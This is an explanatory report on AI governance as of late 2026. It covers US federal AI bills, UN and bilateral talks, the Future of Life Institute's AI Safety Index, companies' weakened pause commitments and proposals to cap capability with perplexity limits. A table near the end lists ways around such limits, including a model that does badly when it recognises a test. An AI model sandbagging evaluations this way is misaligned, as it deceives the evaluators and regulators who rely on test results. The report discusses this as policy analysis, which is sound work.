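By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the bills described below had become law by early December.

The most restrictive bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

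The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system able to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". MIRI's draft treaty, published the year before, uses almost the same test. This is the closest match in wording between a roadmap and a federal bill. The idea is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely, but the sponsors and MIRI could both have drawn on an earlier source. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill sets no conditions for ending the prohibition.

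Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill was still unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Three other proposals have a better chance of becoming the basis of a law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

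| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| How it restricts models | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Advanced models need approval before release | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

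All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws. This is a big change from the White House's March recommendations and closer to what the Future of Life Institute wanted, though many others also opposed pre-emption.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, contains the most ideas from roadmaps. It would let evaluators test models before companies use them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how many resources go into developing them, and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

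Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to deter that kind of research, and researchers at the AI Futures Project have worked on ways to audit how companies divide their compute. Either effort could have helped lead to the bill. But by late 2026 some AI company leaders were also calling for a slower pace, so it is hard to credit any one group.

Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028, around Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI will fully automate AI research.

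The three bills may not get even that far before they lapse. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which may help. But only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and any bill would still normally need the signature of a president who prefers companies to police themselves.

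### What other governments have done

Most international agreements on frontier AI in 2026 were declarations. In July, 170 countries joined companies and civil society in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, calls for independent tests before release, published safety protocols, and monitoring and reporting of incidents. Roadmaps often make these requests, but here they are the co-leads' own views and are not binding.

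The co-leads also want the UN to take immediate steps. A new UN scientific panel presented its first assessment in Geneva, and they want a formal way for its findings to reach the negotiators before the next round in May 2027. They also propose a common safety baseline that draws on existing frameworks, a fund to help poorer countries take part, and joint trials of AI rules by small groups of countries. Their suggested sources for the baseline include OECD principles, a G7 code of conduct, a UNESCO recommendation and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, but no roadmap from a campaign group. Such groups may still have influenced those frameworks, but governments evidently find it easier to cite documents that governments or standards bodies have already endorsed.

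In September, heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The title uses the language of safety campaigners, but such a statement creates no legal duties for AI companies. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, responded by urging pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

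The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Both ideas appear in many roadmaps, including the Singapore Consensus. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it lets each company decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

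Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments have not yet done so.

The talks between the United States and China could matter more, because no treaty on superintelligence would work without both countries. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scher and colleagues had recommended secure lines between officials as an early step towards their proposed treaty. But governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, so the new channel is weak evidence that anyone followed MIRI's advice.

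When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has accepted inspections or limits on training, the central demands of both MIRI's draft and Plan A.

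The European Union has binding rules on AI, but it has delayed some of them. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay concerns particular uses of AI more than the development of frontier models. Separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must test them and report serious incidents. These requirements are closer to what most roadmaps request than anything in US federal law.

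From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans apps that create sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The ban addresses the poor adoption of existing safeguards, which the Singapore Consensus had criticised. But European legislators had plenty of other reasons to act, since the harm was already visible and few companies would defend it in public.

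## Do AI companies follow the recommendations?

Most safety measures for frontier AI are still voluntary, so their effect depends on what companies choose to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' practices with those that safety researchers recommend. Its coverage has grown from six companies in the first edition, in November 2024, to nine in the fourth, in July 2026.

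### How the Index grades companies

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They used company documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the categories in their area of expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six category grades.

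| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
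| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. One passage in the full report gives OpenAI a C+. The order of the leading companies is more stable. Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI in the summer 2025 edition, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), and is still behind.

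Four companies' grades fell between the last two editions and only Meta's rose. Changes in method may explain some of this, because the institute added a judge and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey.

The judges' comments are more useful than the grades for seeing which recommendations companies follow:

| Recommendation | What the judges found |
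|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Five of the nine companies have one |
| Publish a whistleblower policy | Only Anthropic and OpenAI have done so |
| Run uplift studies | No company ran them on the flagship models in the Index |
| Get independent review of safety tests | Almost no company does, and some pay their outside testers |
| Test models before using them internally | Only OpenAI disclosed the timing, and its outside tests finished after a period of broad internal use |

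Companies seem readier to publish documents than to let outsiders check their work or delay it.

### How far to trust the grades

The Index relies mainly on what companies disclose, and the institute has to assume that their official reports are true. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. The institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, which experts ranked among the most important security measures. A low grade can therefore mean that a company has poor safeguards or that it doesn't disclose them. The judges disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

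The institute says it chose judges for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several have taken public positions on AI policy. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which co-sponsored California's frontier AI law. David Krueger founded Evitable, another advocacy group, and Stuart Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute keeps each judge's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the other judges.

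The institute is a campaigner too. It says the Index is meant to create "reputational pressure", and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute itself published. If the judges weighted indicators equally, this one would make up a tenth of one category, or a sixtieth of the overall score. The difference between an F and an A on it would be:

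4 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.07 points

That is very little, although it is more than OpenAI needed for a C+.

Weighting the six categories equally has a larger effect. Without the existential safety category, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-. Readers who share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about loss of control may prefer that figure. They can still use the factual findings, such as which companies have published a framework, because these depend much less on the judges' views.

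### What companies have promised about slowing down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own if its models approached certain red lines. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. The Index's judges found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. One judge wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

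Russell went further, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The other judges' comments support the narrower claim that companies allow themselves to relax their standards if competitors have weaker ones, which could lead to the release of an unsafe model.

Meanwhile, companies were speaking more favourably about a collective slowdown. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. The companies did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

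In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work to prevent risks needed time to keep up. Vonk (2026) notes in a blog post, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, that Amodei set out three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two are requests to the rest of the industry.

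According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported a voluntary slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for the option of slowing down. Their employers could not easily create that option alone.

| 2026 | Statement | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's revised policy | Considering a pause, depending on competitors |
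| By July | Support for a pause from three companies' leaders | Nothing unless rivals in several countries also stop |
| September | Amodei's essay | Permanent access to Anthropic for outside evaluators |
| September | Altman's support for a slowdown | No particular pace or date |
| September | Petition by AI workers | Nothing, since it is a request to the government |

The access for evaluators is the most concrete of these. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent. It addresses one of the Index's main complaints, the lack of independent review. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is moving too fast, but they can't make it slow down.

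### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Companies that want to slow down together need a shared measure of how far each has got. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of limits and go beyond each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

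A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, also called loss, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each correct token in a text of N tokens and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = –(1/N) × Σ ln p

Lower scores are better. A model that gave the correct token a 50% chance every time would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Developers measure the score after pretraining, before they train the model further to reason, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

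Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him suggesting that companies should not cross a first limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

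The companies would have to agree quickly. OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, all tested on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, compared with about seven weeks at the new one.

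Altman and Brockman's proposal aims to limit how far AI exceeds people, but it relies on perplexity scores, which do not show how a model compares with a person. Somebody would still have to decide which score counts as too far above human ability.

### Why the measure matters

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily manipulate it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers or actions.

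OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit set just below their loss would have allowed both models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast AI would progress under a limit that stopped companies from improving pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this held for leading companies under a limit, progress that would otherwise take a year would take about 23 months. It could take less time, because companies would move money and staff into reinforcement learning.

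The limit could still slow AI considerably if companies didn't manipulate their scores. The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice this trick but might have trouble with subtler ones, such as an unusual training goal that raises the model's perplexity for a plausible technical reason.

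Even honest scores can be hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their scores are:

100 ÷ 125 = 0.80

100 ÷ 160 ≈ 0.63

A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim says the measure would make Anthropic look closer to a limit than it is, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters and using the same test text for every company would easily fix this.

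Better algorithms weaken the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty every year. A perplexity limit would account for any algorithmic improvement that made a model better at predicting text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute alone for this reason. Perplexity also falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

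Every measure in the main proposals leaves companies some way to make more capable AI without breaking the limit:

| What the limit applies to | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|
| Compute used in training | Find more efficient algorithms |
| Perplexity | Improve the model after pretraining, or distort its predictions |
| Performance on dangerous tasks | Use a model that does badly when it recognises a test |
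| Share of compute spent on research | Disguise research as other work |

A combination of limits would be harder to evade. Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity proposal as a start, but want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki does not propose. They also want limits on research into better pretraining methods. Otherwise, as under Plan A, companies could accumulate unused improvements while the perplexity limit was in force and use them all at once when it ended.

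### Pressure on the companies

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's retreat from its pause commitments. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

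Anthropic may merit criticism despite having the best overall grade in the Index, because that grade is only a C+ and investors, employees and officials may trust the company more for presenting itself as careful. However, criticising the company that discloses most could teach others to disclose less. Tegmark also co-founded the institute that publishes the Index, so the statement is not fully independent of it.

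Amodei had defended the company's approach two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to get companies to compete on safety. This explains why Anthropic builds frontier AI, but not why it gave up a promise about when it would stop.

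The lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed on 12 November goes further by asking a San Francisco court to block development of the most advanced models. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

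Soon after the suit began, OpenAI set out its general case for continuing to develop AI. Altman and Brockman argue that AI is already helping with science, medicine and national security, and that competition prevents a concentration of power. A court order would bind all five companies, so none would have to slow down alone, but Chinese developers could continue. Using executives' warnings as evidence could also discourage them from speaking openly about danger.

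### Are voluntary commitments enough?

Voluntary commitments can start quickly. METR was assessing Anthropic within weeks of Amodei's essay, while most requirements in the SAFE AI Act would begin only 18 months after it became law. Companies can also share information that a regulator would not have known to ask for. OpenAI published its loss figures even though they help competitors judge its progress, and Anthropic published its own about two weeks later. The discussion exposed weaknesses in using perplexity as a limit before anyone had written it into law.

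The commitments to pause are much less reassuring, because each company wants its rivals to stop too, and if they all wait for one another, nobody stops. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable. A law that applied to every competitor would address this directly, at least within one country.

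Some evidence suggests that laws change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, while the promise to pause unilaterally, which no law requires, became weaker. But laws aren't always enough. Mistral has no published framework, even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules.

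An enforceable limit would also need a measure that works. A law based only on perplexity would have the same gaps as a voluntary agreement and would be harder to correct. The case for enforcing requirements is stronger where officials can already define them, such as access for independent evaluators, reports of serious incidents, and confidential disclosure of loss figures and research compute. Companies could keep experimenting with limits in the meantime, and regulators would have the data to judge which ones worked.
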